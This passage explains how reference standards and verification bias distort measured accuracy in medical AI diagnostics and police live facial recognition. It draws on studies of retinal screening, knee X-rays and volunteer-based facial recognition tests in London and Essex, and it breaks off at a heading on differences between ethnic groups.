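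An ordinary confidence interval does not always reveal this problem. Researchers often calculate one by drawing repeated samples from the study's own data, but if the data contain no misses, the samples won't either. In one study of the PSA blood test, only 11% of the men had a biopsy. The published figures implied that no cancers were found among men under 60 with the lowest PSA levels, a group that Cronin and Vickers put at about 2,300. Results from another trial, which took biopsies regardless of PSA level, suggest that well over 100 men in this group had cancer.

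A correction for verification bias can depend almost entirely on one person. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed a study in which 403 men each had three screening tests for prostate cancer. The researchers offered a biopsy to any man with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a separate computer program had flagged something on his scan. The Begg–Greenes formula applies his result to the other 220. Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random sample of the people who test negative.

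Checking a random sample of unflagged cases can take a lot of work. In the running example, staff find one person with the condition for every four flags they check, but only one for every 234 unflagged cases. That may be practical if the check is a second look at a stored image, but a biopsy would expose hundreds of healthy people to discomfort and possible complications for the sake of a better estimate. Cronin and Vickers leave open whether this is justified for any particular disease. In other settings, a random check is hardly possible. Police who use facial recognition on a crowd can't stop every tenth passer-by to establish who they are, but they can use planted cases, people with known identities whom the system should recognise.

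### A better test for the flagged cases

A common compromise, called differential verification, is to give the flagged cases the best available test and the others something cheaper or safer, such as a telephone call a few weeks later. Every case then has a reference answer, but the answers for flagged and unflagged cases come from different standards.

Suppose the flagged cases in the running example get a perfect test, while the unflagged cases get a follow-up call that finds only half the misses. The trial records 20 misses instead of 40, and the sensitivity appears to be 160 out of 180, or 89%. The trial counts the other 20 as healthy people whom the AI correctly cleared.

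Kohn and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 55 had angiography, which found clots in five. Doctors only monitored the other 76, and none of them developed signs of a clot. Combining the two groups suggests that a normal or nearly normal scan is right 96% of the time (126 out of 131). The study's researchers said this was an upper limit, because angiography might have found clots in some of the 76.

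A test can look more accurate than it is when the disease can clear up without treatment. Kohn and colleagues consider pain in the lower right abdomen as a test for appendicitis in children. If a child with mild appendicitis has this pain, surgeons remove the inflamed appendix and the test counts as correct. If the same child has no such pain, doctors wait, the inflammation settles, and the test again counts as correct. Because the test counts as correct either way, both sensitivity and specificity come out too high. Diseases that become detectable only during follow-up make both figures too low.

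The right choice between the two standards is not always obvious. De Groot and colleagues note that a laboratory examination of the appendix can detect even a few inflamed cells, but a doctor may care more about whether the patient would recover without surgery. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each standard. They also reanalysed a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients try to straighten the injured arm. Those who couldn't had an X-ray, while most of the others got a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. Contrary to the study's plan, 181 patients who could straighten the arm also had an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays of everyone would have shown. By that estimate, the share of "no fracture" results that were correct fell below 97%, the minimum the test was supposed to reach.

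Evaluations of AI have the same weakness. *Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification* (2026) reports that patients whom the AI rated as low risk were unlikely to have cancer. But tissue samples came mainly from patients referred for further investigation, and some low-risk patients had no long-term follow-up available. These limits, which the paper acknowledges, make the evidence that low-risk patients were unlikely to have cancer weaker than it first appears.

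### Looking again only at disagreements

In discrepant analysis, researchers compare an AI with an imperfect reference, such as one radiologist's reading, and ask a senior expert to review only the cases where the two disagree. The expert's answer replaces the original reference answer in those cases, and the researchers recalculate the AI's accuracy. This may save the expert's time, but the expert never sees the cases in which the AI and the radiologist made the same mistake.

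The FDA gives an example using the same 220 people as its earlier calculation of sensitivity. The example compares a new test with an older, imperfect method. It also includes each person's true condition, which researchers would not know in a real study of this kind.

| New test | Older method | People | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
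| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two methods agree on 211 of the 220 people, or 95.9%. Researchers who use discrepant analysis retest only the nine people in the middle rows. In this example they use a perfect test, which agrees with the new test in eight cases and with the older method in one. After the researchers change those eight reference answers, the new test agrees with the revised reference on 219 people, or 99.5%.

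Both methods were wrong about seven people in the first and last rows, and those errors remain in the reference. Even though all the retests were correct, the revised table gives the new test a sensitivity of 98% (45 of 46 people with the condition), when the true sensitivity is 86% (44 of 51).

This procedure can't lower measured agreement, because a retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA observes that even a coin flip in place of the retest would raise agreement. With nine disagreements, coin flips would resolve four or five in the new test's favor on average, raising agreement from 95.9% to about 98%.

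The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from only the cases where two methods disagree. Retesting only those cases with a perfect test can show which method is right more often when they differ, but not how accurate either one is. Researchers also need to apply a true reference standard to at least some of the cases where the methods agree. If they check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, they can weight the results much as in the Begg–Greenes correction.

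Laboratory researchers still use this practice, although *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect standard, notes that it is typically not recommended. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses, ran a third test on the samples where the two disagreed, and then evaluated both again using the majority result as the reference. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) took a better approach, investigating the disagreements and reporting the findings but leaving the original performance figures unchanged.

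Normal care in breast screening programmes can produce the same pattern. In the most common arrangement in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI replaces one of two radiologists, and another specialist settles the cases where the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to call back, but as a reference standard for the AI it would leave out every cancer that both the AI and the remaining radiologist missed.

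### How far these flaws shift results

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) tried to measure the effect of such flaws on published results. They compared studies with and without each flaw, using 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of studies of the same test). Only one study had none of the flaws they looked for.

They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the condition divided by the odds among people without it. For the AI in the running example, these odds are 160 to 40 and 490 to 9,310, which gives a ratio of 76. Studies with differential verification reported odds ratios 1.6 times as high, on average, as studies with a single standard (confidence interval 0.9 to 2.9, so the data are also compatible with no effect). For an AI with 95% specificity, a 1.6-fold increase would make a true sensitivity of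 80% look like about 86%. An earlier study by Lijmer and colleagues found roughly a twofold increase.

For partial verification, the ratio was 1.1 (confidence interval 0.7 to 1.7), but this is weak evidence that the flaw does little harm, because the odds ratio is a poor measure of it. In the running example, the uncorrected sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 66% give an odds ratio of 76, the same as the true figures of 80% and 95%, because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel out. Rutjes and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why they found no consistent effect. A hospital relying on the uncorrected figures would expect to miss 2% of cases but would miss 20%, and the odds ratio would not show the difference.

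The effect of differential verification also varied considerably between meta-analyses, so dividing a study's odds ratio by 1.6 does not reliably correct it. According to Kohn and colleagues, the size of the distortion depends on how often the test result determines which standard a patient gets and how often the two standards would disagree. Both frequencies vary with the disease and with how a clinic works.

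## How an independent reference standard is built

To build a reference standard, a trial's organisers must define the condition, choose where the right answers will come from, and decide what the judges may see and how to settle their disagreements. They should make these decisions before they know how the AI performed, because each one can change its measured accuracy.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for much of this process. The study used 6,904 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from a hospital in Seoul. The AI checked them for macular degeneration (which damages central vision), diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels from diabetes) and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein). Two of the study's four authors work for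 VUNO, which makes the AI.

### Defining the condition

Many diseases develop gradually, so researchers have to decide at what stage to count a disease as present. Baek and colleagues counted diabetic retinopathy as present only if it had reached the moderate stage or if diabetes had caused swelling in the central retina. If they had included the mild stage, more photographs would have counted as diseased, and the AI would have had to find fainter signs. Researchers who set this threshold after seeing the results could choose whichever stage makes the AI look best.

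The definition also limits what the results apply to. Baek and colleagues excluded 95 photographs from the analysis of macular degeneration because they showed wasting of the retina that could not be reliably attributed to that disease from the available labels. The results therefore do not apply to the advanced form of macular degeneration that involves such wasting.

For an AI that predicts future events, the definition also needs a time limit. *STORM-AI*, the orthopaedic reporting guideline, recommends that researchers state and justify the length of follow-up, because the risk of many outcomes, such as implant failure, changes over time.

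Researchers must also decide what counts as one case. The 6,904 photographs came from 2,593 patients, but the data no longer showed which photographs came from the same patient. Two photographs of one eye provide less information than one photograph from each of two patients, so treating every photograph as a separate case probably makes the study's confidence intervals too narrow.

### Choosing where the right answers come from

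A definitive test, such as a laboratory examination of tissue, usually gives the most reliable answer. But such tests tend to be expensive and hard on patients, so trials that rely on one often check only the flagged cases. Even a definitive test can be wrong. A biopsy needle can miss a small tumour, and if weeks pass between the scan and the biopsy, the disease may have spread or shrunk with treatment.

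Researchers can instead wait to see what happens to the patient. This takes little extra work if someone records the event anyway, as hospitals do with the length of a child's stay. Otherwise, researchers have to follow patients for months or years and will lose touch with some. They miss slow-growing disease if they stop too early, and they include disease that began after the AI's assessment if they wait too long.

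Acting on the AI's output can also change the outcome. If an AI warns that a patient will have a heart attack and the doctors prevent it, a trial that relies on outcomes will count the warning as a false alarm. A silent trial avoids this problem because the doctors never see the warning.

An expert panel can work from existing records, so it can judge every case without any risk to patients. The main drawback is the amount of specialists' time it takes. In the Seoul study, three retina specialists each read all the photographs, for a total of 20,712 readings before they reconsidered any disagreements.

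A panel fails when the records don't contain the answer, as with dental X-rays that don't show the inflammation around a tooth's root. Experts can also differ in how readily they diagnose a disease. The three Seoul specialists saw macular degeneration in 17.4%, 12.5% and 7.8% of the photographs.

Researchers can combine several sources, but the resulting standard depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Suppose two tests each have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and their errors are independent. In the running example, 200 of the 10,000 people have the condition. If a positive result on either test is enough, the combined standard finds 198 of the 200 but also labels 388 healthy people as ill. If both tests must be positive, it wrongly labels only about four healthy people but misses 38 of the 200. From the same test results, the first rule records 586 people with the condition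 and the second about 166. Researchers who chose between these rules after seeing the AI's results could therefore change its apparent accuracy.

### Hiding the AI's output from the judges

*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 318 studies that used a panel to set the right answers. In 31% of them, the test being evaluated was software, such as an AI. Researchers gave the panel the result of the test being evaluated in 18% of the studies, and another 6% did not report whether they did. Most of the studies that showed the result were comparing a new test with one it might replace, but researchers often gave no reason for their choice. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding the result as the more cautious choice, even though this may sometimes make the panel less accurate.

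Judges may also guess the AI's output if the organisers send them only flagged cases or send the flagged cases first. Mixing flagged and unflagged cases in random order prevents this. The AI should also not influence which cases the study excludes. In the Seoul study, only the human judges decided which photographs were too unclear to label.

The experts should also record their judgements separately before they discuss a case. Otherwise, a senior or confident colleague may influence the others, and nobody can find out later how much they disagreed. The Seoul specialists first labelled every photograph without seeing the AI's output or each other's labels.

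The panel should also exclude anyone whose accuracy the study measures. Baek and colleagues tested whether an AI could replace one of the two specialists who read each photograph, with another specialist settling disagreements. They compared this arrangement with one that used only specialists, but those specialists had also helped to set the reference standard. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of incorporation bias in favour of the humans. It may help to explain why the all-human arrangement had a specificity of almost 100% for all three diseases. If two of the three specialists initially saw a disease, the final label almost always agreed with them.

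### Settling disagreements

Kellerhuis and colleagues distinguish four ways in which panels reach an answer.

| Procedure | How the panel decides | Share of the 318 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Experts judge separately, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their answers | 33% |
| Consensus | Experts discuss every case from the start | 27% |
| Staged | Experts judge separately, then discuss the cases on which they disagree | 11% |
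| Tiebreaker | Experts judge separately, and another expert decides the cases on which they disagree | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | | 21% |

Readers cannot tell how the panel arrived at the right answers in one study in five, or how many experts judged each case in 13% of the studies. Many independent panels had only two members, and the researchers did not explain what happened when the two disagreed.

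In Baek and colleagues' study, each specialist first labelled every photograph alone. When their labels differed, each specialist saw the others' labels and looked at the photograph again. If they still disagreed, a senior ophthalmologist decided. This process, called adjudication, saves time because the experts reconsider only the disputed cases. Unlike discrepant analysis, it selects cases by disagreement among the specialists, so the AI has no influence on which ones get a second look. Adjudication can't correct an error that all three specialists made at the start.

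The later steps changed many of the labels for macular degeneration. A majority vote of the specialists' first labels would have found only 84.5% of the 949 photographs labeled with the disease in the final standard. In the remaining 147 or so, at most one of the three specialists had initially seen it. Adjudication changed far fewer labels for the other two diseases, about 14 of 538 for diabetic retinopathy and 6 of 329 for vein occlusion.

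The second look may have corrected those 147 labels, perhaps because one specialist had noticed something the others overlooked. Or the specialist who diagnosed the disease most readily may have persuaded the others. It is impossible to tell which happened from the labels alone, and general evidence is scarce. According to Kellerhuis and colleagues, nobody has established the best design for a panel, or even how the number of experts affects its accuracy. The organisers can at least choose the procedure in advance and keep the first labels, so that others can calculate the AI's accuracy under a different rule.

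### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of how far judges agree is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the judges agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two radiologists each mark 200 of 10,000 scans as suspicious, but only 100 of these are the same scans. They agree on 98% of all scans, but they would have agreed on about 96.1% if each had marked 200 scans at random. Their kappa is therefore (98 − 96.1) ÷ (100 − 96.1), or about 0.49. This reflects better than the 98% figure that each radiologist rejects half of the scans the other finds suspicious.

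Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more judges. In the Seoul study, it was 0.97 for vein occlusion, 0.90 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.66 for macular degeneration. These figures come from the specialists' first labels. Agreement after a discussion would provide little information, because the discussion is meant to produce agreement.

A low kappa shows that some of the judges are often wrong or that the definition is unclear. Judges who share an error also agree, so a high kappa does not show that they are right. Kappa also depends on how common the condition is, which makes kappas from a screening programme and a specialist clinic hard to compare.

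### Cases without a clear answer

Some cases remain unclear even after careful review. The senior ophthalmologist in Seoul could not decide whether 131 photographs showed macular degeneration, whether 47 showed diabetic retinopathy, or whether 23 showed vein occlusion. Baek and colleagues left these photographs out when they calculated accuracy for the disease in question.

Researchers often exclude cases on which a panel disagrees, but this removes some of the hardest cases. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against it because it makes the AI look more accurate than it is. Baek and colleagues accept that their specificity figures may be slightly too high for this reason.

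Researchers can show how much the unclear cases matter by calculating the best and worst possible results. The AI in Seoul found 882 of the 949 photographs with a final label of macular degeneration, a sensitivity of 93%. If all 131 unclear photographs also showed the disease, the sensitivity would be 94% if the AI had flagged every one of them and 82% if it had flagged none. The true figure is probably well inside this range, but the unclear photographs could hide a considerable weakness even though they make up fewer than 2% of the total.

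Another option is to let experts say how sure they are. Only 5% of the studies in the review by Kellerhuis and colleagues did this, and some of those then excluded the uncertain cases, which brings back the original problem. It is better to include the uncertainty when calculating accuracy, but methods for this are still under development.

### One set of answers and two standards

Unclear cases had a much larger effect in the study of knee X-rays by Baltay and colleagues. They examined whether an AI helps people without medical training recognise osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joints wear down, and whether the answer depends on the reference standard.

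Fifty-one Hungarian high school students each judged the same 50 X-rays twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The order of the two sessions was random. This crossover design lets researchers compare each student's judgments with and without the AI. In the session with the AI, students recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their diagnosis.

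The AI was deliberately imperfect so that the students would have errors to reject. Its training data and the 50 test images came from the same large public collection of knee X-rays. According to the public labels, it was right about 35 of the 50 images, missed eight cases and raised seven false alarms.

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (no signs) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 means the signs are doubtful. Baltay and colleagues left out images with a public label of grade 1. Of the images they used, 25 were publicly labeled grade 0 and 25 were labeled grade 2 or higher.

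For the second standard, one qualified radiologist and two radiologists in training graded the images separately. They did not know the public labels, the AI's answers, the students' answers or each other's grades. The researchers added ten more images, many of them doubtful, so that the panel would use the whole scale instead of thinking only in terms of ill and healthy. If all three graded an image 0, or all three graded it 2 or higher, the panel accepted the result without discussion. The panel discussed the other images at a meeting.

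The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful (grade 1). Of the 25 images with a public label of grade 0, it kept six at grade 0, moved 14 to grade 1 and moved five to grade 2 or higher. Of the other 25, it moved nine to grade 1 and none to grade 0.

The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the public labels. Accuracy measured against the panel, on the 27 images with a clear grade, rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The higher scores against the panel do not show that the students were good at the task, because the panel saw osteoarthritis in 21 of the 27 images and a student who always answered "osteoarthritis" would have scored 77.8%.

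The next table shows the effect of the AI's help under different ways of scoring the same answers. The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with and without the AI, so 1 means no effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Source of the right answers | Images scored | Odds ratio | p-value |
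|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 with a clear grade | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| Public labels | The same 27 | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| Public labels | The 23 doubtful images | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Panel, with doubtful images counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Panel, with doubtful images counted as osteoarthritis | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.27 |

The choice of labels hardly matters for the 27 clear images. The apparent benefit shrank mainly because the researchers dropped the 23 doubtful images, where the AI had seemed most useful. On those images, seeing the AI's answer led students to change 116 answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong, as judged by the public labels. But the AI was trained on labels from the same collection. If the panel was right that these images had no clear answer, the students were mostly learning to guess the public labels.

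The last two rows are a more direct test of the effect of changing the labels, because they include all 50 images. The AI had no detectable benefit in either.

Other conclusions also depended on the reference standard. The students rejected about 48% of the AI answers that were wrong by the public labels and about 65% of those that were wrong by the panel's grades, although part of this difference arises because the second figure covers only 27 images. Every wrong AI answer that students accepted was a missed case of osteoarthritis when the researchers dropped the doubtful images, but 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms when they counted those images as healthy. More extraverted students were less accurate by the public labels, but this link disappeared with the panel's grades.

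So a study with the same students and the same answers could report that the AI clearly helped or that it made no detectable difference. Its conclusions could also differ on how well people catch the AI's errors and which errors they accept. This matters when measuring any catch rate, because someone has to decide which of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

The panel members agreed poorly with each other, so the study does not show that the panel was right and the public labels were wrong. Before their meeting, their kappa was 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on the simpler question of whether the knee had osteoarthritis. Two readers who each saw osteoarthritis in half of the images would reach 0.38 by agreeing on 69% of them. Most disagreements about grades were small, but a difference of one grade can decide whether a knee counts as healthy, doubtful or diseased.

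The panel also gave higher grades than the public labels, averaging 1.43 compared with 1.22. This may mean that the public labels missed early disease, or only that the panel had a lower threshold for identifying it. The meeting had no fixed rule for settling disagreements, and some images with identical sets of grades received different final grades. Because the researchers had excluded images with a public label of grade 1, every image that the panel called doubtful (grade 1) necessarily counted as a disagreement with the public labels.

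The AI may still have helped, despite the result against the panel. With only 27 images, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.93 to 1.45. Two other analyses of the same images found a small but significant improvement. The students were also teenagers without medical training, so doctors might have responded to the AI differently. A better way to decide between the two standards would be to use information that neither was based on, such as a more detailed scan or a record of which knees got worse.

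### Estimating accuracy without a right answer

When researchers have several imperfect judges and no way to tell which is right, they sometimes use a latent class model. The model treats the true condition of each case as latent, or hidden, and estimates the prevalence and the judges' error rates that best explain how often each combination of answers occurs.

Suppose an AI and two radiologists each mark every scan as positive or negative. There are eight possible combinations of answers. If P is the share of people with the condition, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three sensitivities, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the three specificities, the share of scans that all three mark as positive should be:

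P × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − P) × (1 − t₁) × (1 − t₂) × (1 − t₃)

The other seven combinations have similar formulas. Because the eight shares must add up to 100%, only seven of them are independent, which is just enough to work out the seven unknowns. Two judges would give only three independent shares for five unknowns, so researchers would need outside information, such as the accuracy of one of the judges.

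The formula multiplies the sensitivities, which is correct only if the judges make errors independently. This assumption often fails when all the judges look at the same image.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 people with the condition in the running example have tumours that do not show up on the scan. The AI and both radiologists will classify these 40 people just as they would healthy people. The model then estimates that only 160 people have the condition and that the AI finds about 158 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 99%. The true figure is 80%. The error cannot be detected from the results, because the model fits the observed answers perfectly.

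More complex latent class models allow for shared errors, but they need either extra assumptions or more tests or raters. Several of these models may also fit the data equally well but give different figures for accuracy. It helps to choose tests or raters that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a blood test and a scan instead of two readings of one scan. Kellerhuis and colleagues suggest more research on combining latent class models with expert panels. Until that research is done, a latent class model is useful mainly as a check on other results.

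### Reporting the standard and judging it

Researchers reporting a study of an AI's diagnostic accuracy can follow STARD-AI, an extension of the general STARD guideline of 2015. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. After consulting more than 240 people, they added 18 new or modified items on subjects such as the data, the AI itself and fairness.

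Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* cover the reference standard, which supplies the right answers. Researchers should describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and state whether they fixed its cut-offs in advance. They should report who labelled the data, what experience the labellers had, and whether the people who applied the reference standard could see the AI's results. They should also explain how they handled indeterminate and missing results, and report the time between the AI's assessment and the reference standard and any treatment patients received in that interval.

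A study can meet all these requirements and still be badly biased. If researchers state that the panel saw the AI's output, their report is complete, but the AI's accuracy may still be overstated. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises reviewers to assess completeness of reporting separately from risk of bias.

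Reviewers have mostly assessed the risk of bias with QUADAS-2, a tool from 2011. It covers patient selection, the test under evaluation, the reference standard, and the study's flow and timing. On the *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, reviewers answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to questions such as whether the reference standard is likely to be correct, whether the people who interpreted it knew the test result, and whether every patient received it.

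Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, found 27 reviews of diagnostic AI that had used QUADAS-2. Those reviews rated 121 of 423 studies, or 29%, as having a high or unclear risk of bias from the reference standard. This may understate the problem, because no question in QUADAS-2 directly addresses whether an AI learned its errors from the same labels used to test it.

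A new version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first describe an ideal trial for their question and then compare each real study with it. They now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study (*Quadas-3*, 2026). In the Seoul study, for example, reviewers could have more confidence in the reference standard for vein occlusion, where the specialists nearly always agreed, than in the one for macular degeneration.

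QUADAS-3 is not specific to AI. Researchers announced a version for AI, QUADAS-AI, in 2021 and published a development plan in 2024, but Kachmar and colleagues found no finished version when they last searched, on 30 September 2026. One review of dental AI describes its method as QUADAS-AI but cites only the 2021 announcement, so readers need to check which questions the reviewers used.

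## Planted test cases in police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Essex Police, a force to the east of London, has used it regularly since August 2024. Cameras film a street, and software from Corsight scores how closely each face resembles the photographs on the list. A score at or above a threshold, 55 out of 100 in Essex, triggers an alert.

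The procedure published by Essex Police (2026) then requires an operator to compare the two images. If they seem to match, the operator notifies an officer on the street, who decides separately whether to approach the person and then checks their identity from documents or fingerprints. An alert alone is not normally grounds for arrest. Two people therefore assess each alert before any arrest, much as EU law requires for some biometric systems, and the conversation in the street usually shows whether the software was right.

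No such check exists for a wanted person who walks past without triggering an alert. This is another case of partial verification.

### People the cameras miss

*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises Essex Police's facial recognition deployments, describes a rare case in which the force learned something about its system's misses. In October 2024, cameras in Southend-on-Sea scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people. The scans produced five alerts, which led to three arrests and one approach to the wrong person.

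While investigating that mistake, the force ran the footage again with the threshold lowered to 40. The same five alerts appeared, along with four new ones. Officers who compared the images thought the four were probably people on the watchlist, but by then nobody could ask them to confirm who they were. If the officers were right, the live system had found four wanted people and missed these four. It may also have missed others who scored below 40.

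### The London trials

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten operational trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Researchers from the University of Essex observed six of them, and their report, *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2* (2019), analyses 42 alerts.

| What happened after the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
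| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 of the 42 matches and stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, gives the error rate as 81%, because only eight of the 42 matches proved correct. That calculation counts 20 people as errors although nobody established their identity. Officers probably had good reason to reject most of the 16 matches they rejected, but their judgement is the only evidence, and they had also accepted 14 matches that were wrong. Among the 22 people whose identity officers checked, the error rate was 64%.

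The Metropolitan Police had commissioned the report and, according to Thompson, attacked its findings.

Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li later questioned whether deployments like these should count as trials. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* summarises their argument that a controlled test uses volunteers, whereas police used the London deployments to look for wanted people. The deployments were therefore live policing, and passers-by bore the consequences of the errors. Yeung and Li also examined 69 South Wales Police deployments. They accept testing in real conditions, which Yeung calls an important opportunity, but they found that earlier trials had neglected the technology's effects on people and society.

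The distinction affects the evidence as well as the ethics. When police use a system only to look for wanted people, they cannot measure how many it misses, because nobody knows how many walked past.

### Volunteers with known identities

Planted cases solve this problem. The organisers recruit volunteers, photograph them for a watchlist and have them walk past the cameras among the public. The organisers then know the correct result for every walk, whether or not the software produces an alert.

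The Metropolitan Police obtained government funding for a test of this kind in August 2021, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's national measurement institute. In July and August 2022, 401 volunteers mingled with the crowds at five live police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. They came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, a youth organisation. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff logged each walk by scanning a barcode on the volunteer's badge. In total, they logged 3,988 walks among roughly 132,000 members of the public.

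The volunteers were not on the watchlist the police used that day. Researchers instead saved the video and later ran it through the software twice. In the first run, the watchlist held the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 police custody images, so every walk should have produced an alert. For the second run, they removed the volunteers' photographs, so any alert about a volunteer was false. They discarded alerts about members of the public, whose identities they did not know.

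The two runs give two rates with different denominators:

true positive identification rate = correctly identified walks by people on the watchlist ÷ all walks by people on the watchlist

false positive identification rate = walks by people not on the watchlist that trigger an alert ÷ all walks by people not on the watchlist

The first is sensitivity, and the second is 1 minus specificity.

Because the video still exists, the laboratory can use it to test other software. It first evaluated a product from the Japanese company NEC. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives these results for Corsight's product with the 180,000-image watchlist:

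| Threshold | True positive identification rate | False alerts in the 3,988 walks |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 |

Seven false alerts in 3,988 walks is a rate of about 0.17%. Police watchlists are much shorter than 180,000 images, and a shorter list gives fewer chances for a false match. The laboratory therefore divided the rate by ten to estimate 0.017% (1 in 5,700) for a list of 18,000, and by 100 to estimate 0.002% (1 in 57,000) for a list of 1,800.

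Suppose 30,000 people walk past, ten of whom are on the watchlist. With 18,000 images on the watchlist, the software would produce about nine correct alerts and five false ones, so over a third of the alerts would be wrong. With 1,800 images, it would produce about one false alert for every two deployments of this size.

These estimates are imprecise because only three volunteers triggered the seven false alerts. The laboratory's breakdown by ethnicity and gender implies that one Black woman triggered about five of the seven, on roughly half of her walks. One more or one fewer person like her among the 401 would have changed the rate substantially.

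### Why one test found 89% and the other 51%

Essex Police also commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge, which Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey reported in March 2026. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past police cameras in Chelmsford. At the operating threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False identifications were extremely rare.

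| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date of filming | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| How the software ran | During a live deployment | Later, on saved video |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Correctly identified | 50.7% | 89.3% |

A tool that misses one wanted person in ten is very different from one that misses one in two. Both figures are for a threshold of 55, so the threshold does not explain the gap in any simple way. The length of the watchlist does not explain it either. The laboratory used a far longer list than Essex Police does, but it expects list length to have almost no effect on the true positive identification rate.

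The two tests may have used different versions of the software. The laboratory tested the version called Apollo 4, while Jennings describes the Cambridge test only as a study of the Corsight algorithm. If the versions differed, a score of 55 might not mean the same thing in both, because a threshold is specific to the software that produces the scores.

Filming conditions differed between the two studies. The laboratory's five days were all bright and sunny summer days, while the Chelmsford cameras were filming in February. The rate ranged from 84% to 93% even among the five summer days, a statistically significant difference, so conditions matter, but that range is far smaller than the gap between the studies. Live operation may matter too. Essex Police warns in its procedure that an overloaded system may skip video frames and miss alerts, whereas software processing a recording does not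 have to keep up with a crowd.

The counting rules could also have a large effect on the measured recognition rate. The laboratory counted each walk once, as a success if either of its two cameras produced an alert. If the software never detected the volunteer's face, the walk counted as a miss. If another team counted each camera's view separately, a volunteer recognised by only one of two cameras would score 50% instead of 100%. Jennings's summary of the Cambridge study does not give the study's counting rule, so this possible explanation still needs to be checked.

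These differences do not establish why the two teams' results differed. Running one team's video through the other's software and scoring the results under both sets of rules would help to separate their effects. In November 2025, the Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises Essex public services, suggested that Essex Police bring the teams together to work out the reason. The force's account of its response, *Live Facial Recognition*, describes discussions with the supplier, the committee and the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, but no meeting between the two teams.

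### Differences between ethnic groups

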